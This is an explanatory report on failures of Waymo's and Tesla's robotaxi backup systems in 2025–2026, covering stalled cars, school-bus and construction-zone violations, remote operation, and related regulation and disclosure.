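### San Francisco: a backup with too many requests

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but they also sent more requests for confirmation than Waymo's agents could answer promptly, and cars were left waiting at junctions and in traffic lanes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that they were stalled for two minutes or more. Since 1,500 cars would be half of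 Waymo's national fleet, the figure may count separate stops by fewer cars.

At least three robotaxis hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders had to move two. Waymo eventually suspended its service and told its cars to pull over and park.

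Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a backlog forms. Suppose a fleet has 600 cars and 20 agents, and each request takes an agent half a minute. The agents can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request every two hours, so the fleet sends five a minute. That keeps only two or three agents busy, and the fleet seems to have plenty to spare.

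Then the power fails, and each car needs help once every five minutes of driving. At first the fleet sends 120 requests a minute, three times what the agents can answer. The queue grows until 400 cars are stopped and 200 are driving, because 200 cars send 40 requests a minute, which the agents can keep up with. At 40 answers a minute, each stopped car waits ten minutes. The table compares some remedies.

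| Agents | Driving time between requests | Cars standing | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 minutes | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 40 | 5 minutes | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| 20 | 10 minutes | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 40 | 10 minutes | about 30 | about half a minute |
| 20 | 20 minutes | about 15 | about half a minute |

The backup fails in this example even though every agent gives the right answer. A fleet can share a few agents when its cars need help at different times, but not when the same unexpected event affects them all at once. Increasing the time between requests from 5 to 20 minutes, for instance by weakening the acceptance test, removes nearly all of the queue without adding agents.

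A real backlog can get worse in ways the example leaves out. Smith noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may need to free certain cars first. He suspects that many companies manage their queues of requests poorly, which could make delays longer than a shortage of agents alone would.

Smith also suggested two other explanations before Waymo published its account. The outage might have cut the cars' wireless connections, or the cars might have rejected everything the agents recommended. Axios reported that the outage disrupted mobile phone networks, but Waymo attributes the delays to the spike in requests. The remedy depends on the cause, since hiring more agents would not help a car that has no connection or rejects their advice.

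Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The company told the city that it had since improved its staffing for major incidents and set up a system to prioritize problems. It also weakened the test for crossing dark junctions by giving its cars the outage information mentioned earlier.

The crossings in December provide some evidence that the change is safe. Waymo says its cars crossed the 7,000 dark junctions without incident. If the crossings were independent and comparable, this would put the chance of an incident per crossing below about one in 2,300, with 95% confidence. But those cars either were confident enough to cross alone or had received confirmation. The change affects the crossings where the software was unsure, which may be more dangerous. To estimate their risk, Waymo would need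 to examine how often its agents told a car not to go.

### Austin: a backup with the wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus was on the opposite side of the road, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended, so traffic in both directions had to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

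1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, travelling in the same direction as the Waymo car.
5. The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

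Nobody was hurt. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or explained why the agent gave the wrong answer.

The primary system handled the first part of the encounter better than the human drivers around it, and its request for help was reasonable. The backup made the mistake, and the car acted on it. All the companies Markey questioned had said their software would ignore dangerous advice. But software can recognise bad advice only if it has evidence against it, and a system usually requests help because its own evidence is unclear.

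The software should still combine the agent's answer with what the car's sensors show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software meets 1,000 vehicles that each have a 90% chance of being a school bus with active signals, and that agents answer 99% of questions correctly. On average, 900 of the vehicles are such buses, and agents wrongly answer "No" for nine of them. Agents correctly answer "No" for 99 of the other 100 vehicles. About 8% of the "No" answers (9 of 108) therefore concern a real school bus with active signals, which is a high risk when children may be crossing the road.

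The car could also have requested a second opinion or stayed where it was. It had already stopped and the bus would soon leave, so waiting would have caused only a short delay. Stopping was probably a better choice than weakening the acceptance test or switching to a backup.

An earlier fault had also made Waymo's cars stop for school buses and then drive on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, contains the company's explanation. The cars had a rule to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus. The rule about priority vehicles then overrode the rule to stop, and the car drove on without any person being involved.

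Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin, including at least four after the update. The school district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running, but the company refused. A temporary halt would have put the whole fleet in a safe state, though Waymo would have lost trips in the mornings and afternoons.

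Waymo argues that its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and are safer around them than human drivers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that Waymo's cars commit perhaps ten times as many school bus violations as human drivers. Settling this would require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each met a stopped school bus in Austin, and Waymo's nationwide figure of "thousands" is too vague for that.

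In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The period after the update was much longer than the period before it, so most incidents could have come afterwards even if the update reduced their rate. For example, if there were ten incidents a month for three months before the update and four a month for nine school months after it, the monthly rate would have fallen by 60%, yet 36 of the 66 incidents would have come after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is consistent with an improvement, although a citation requires someone to notice the violation. The later incidents show that the update did not eliminate the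 problem.

### San Antonio: slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The incident happened in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. Nobody was hurt.

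The software had detected the danger, so a better detector for unknown inputs would not have solved the problem. It switched to a degraded mode that did not suit this hazard. Slowing down makes a collision less harmful, but a slow car can still stall or float in deep water.

A remote agent might not have helped either, because the depth of muddy water is hard to judge from a camera image and the agent would have seen little that the software had not. Stopping before the water or turning around would have been safer if the water was not rising and traffic behind could stop.

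Waymo responded on the same day by changing its cars' maps and adding restrictions for bad weather, so that the cars would avoid fast roads with a high risk of flooding. This works like a strict acceptance test applied before the car reaches the water. The software does not have to judge the water's depth, but the cars are also kept off many roads that turn out to be dry.

The restrictions applied to all 3,791 cars in the recall. NHTSA noted in a later letter that the final remedy was still under development. In May, Waymo suspended its whole service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). The suspension was an inconvenience for a taxi company, but an ambulance service could not avoid bad weather so easily.

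### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 such cases. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

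The seven entries on a single day illustrate how a fleet differs from a group of human drivers. If one car fails in a situation, the next car to arrive with the same software is likely to fail too. A passenger told CBS News, in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, that his car sped up inside a construction zone in May while police chased it.

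Waymo stopped using freeways, updated the software and resumed on 25 June. The update makes a car slow down as soon as it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and lets agents give it more help there. But cars entered closed lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and in three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their use there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and is still working on a remedy.

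A second recall in November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a collision occurred after one car, which had been following an officer's directions, briefly lost sight of the officer because something blocked its view. A car that stops on an officer's signal needs to keep following that signal after losing sight of the officer, just as a car stopped for a school bus should wait until the stop arms fold back. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

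### Remote driving

Tesla gives its remote workers more control than Waymo does, allowing them to drive a robotaxi at up to 10 miles per hour. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin under remote driving. In July 2025, a remote operator took over at the safety monitor's request, sped up, drove onto the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another operator hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 miles per hour. Both cars had a monitor behind the wheel and no passengers.

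A remote driver replaces the primary completely, so the car depends on the person's view of the road and on the connection. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a 0.3-second delay can make remote driving dangerous. At 9 miles per hour, a car covers about 1.2 metres in that time. Tesla did not tell the senator how long its delays are, and the crash data do not show whether delay caused either accident.

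When remote workers only give advice, the car's software still does the steering and braking and can react immediately if someone steps into the road. But if the software cannot find a way out, a person may need to drive the car. In San Francisco, firefighters sometimes had to move Waymo cars because the remote workers could not.

### What the law requires of a backup

The main international rules on automated driving are not yet in force everywhere. In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel texts: a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own laws, and draft UN Regulation No. 185, which would let countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the countries concerned on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months, it takes effect at the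 end of January 2027. The United States does not belong to the agreement behind Regulation No. 185, so it would not cover Waymo's American fleet.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, summarises the requirements for backups. Automated systems that rely on a person in the car to take over must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new term for a minimal risk condition. Other systems must work without such a person. In both cases, the car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

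The rules do not prescribe a particular kind of backup, but manufacturers must describe how the system responds to failures. A list of amendments on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, gives fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems and the removal of functions as possible responses. The site's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* regulation records that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and monitoring on the road. This approach suits unknown inputs, which a fixed set of tests cannot include, but it leaves much to the manufacturer's judgement and the quality of its reports.

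Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It mentions technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this, but does not specify when a system should switch to a backup. It also requires protection against inputs that attackers design to cause mistakes. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 15 will not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

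California has responded more directly to cars that block emergency services. A state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. In April, the state announced rules that let local officials keep driverless cars out of certain areas during an emergency and let police cite the companies for traffic violations (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*). Keeping cars out of an area reduces requests when agents are busiest.

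### Which events reach the records

Companies disclose little about how often their cars need a backup. All seven that Markey asked refused to say how often remote workers intervene. May Mobility argued that such figures could mislead because companies measure them differently. That is a fair objection to ranking the companies, but each company's figures could still show whether its cars need less help over time.

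Waymo was similarly reluctant to discuss the San Francisco outage. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January, the company told a state regulator only that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". At the city's hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic. Tesla had asked NHTSA to keep parts of its crash reports confidential, so the role of remote drivers in its two crashes became public only later.

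The number of known incidents also depends on monitoring, so a city with few reports may simply have few cameras. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and Koopman considers this the main reason most of the reports come from there. In Atlanta, reports depended on people who happened to see a violation.

Like accident investigations, these records leave out most successes, such as an agent correctly identifying a school bus. If agents answered 10,000 requests a day and were right 99.9% of the time, they would still make ten mistakes a day, so a single wrong answer in Austin does not show that Waymo's agents are unreliable. Crash statistics do not make up for this omission. Waymo says that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in San Francisco, but this figure excludes failures that do not cause a crash, such as delaying an ambulance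 for 40 minutes.

The UN rules may improve this, since manufacturers will have to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). But in April SAE pointed out a gap in the draft, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. If a car waiting in a traffic lane counts as having reached that condition, hundreds of robotaxis could stall without manufacturers having to report any of them.
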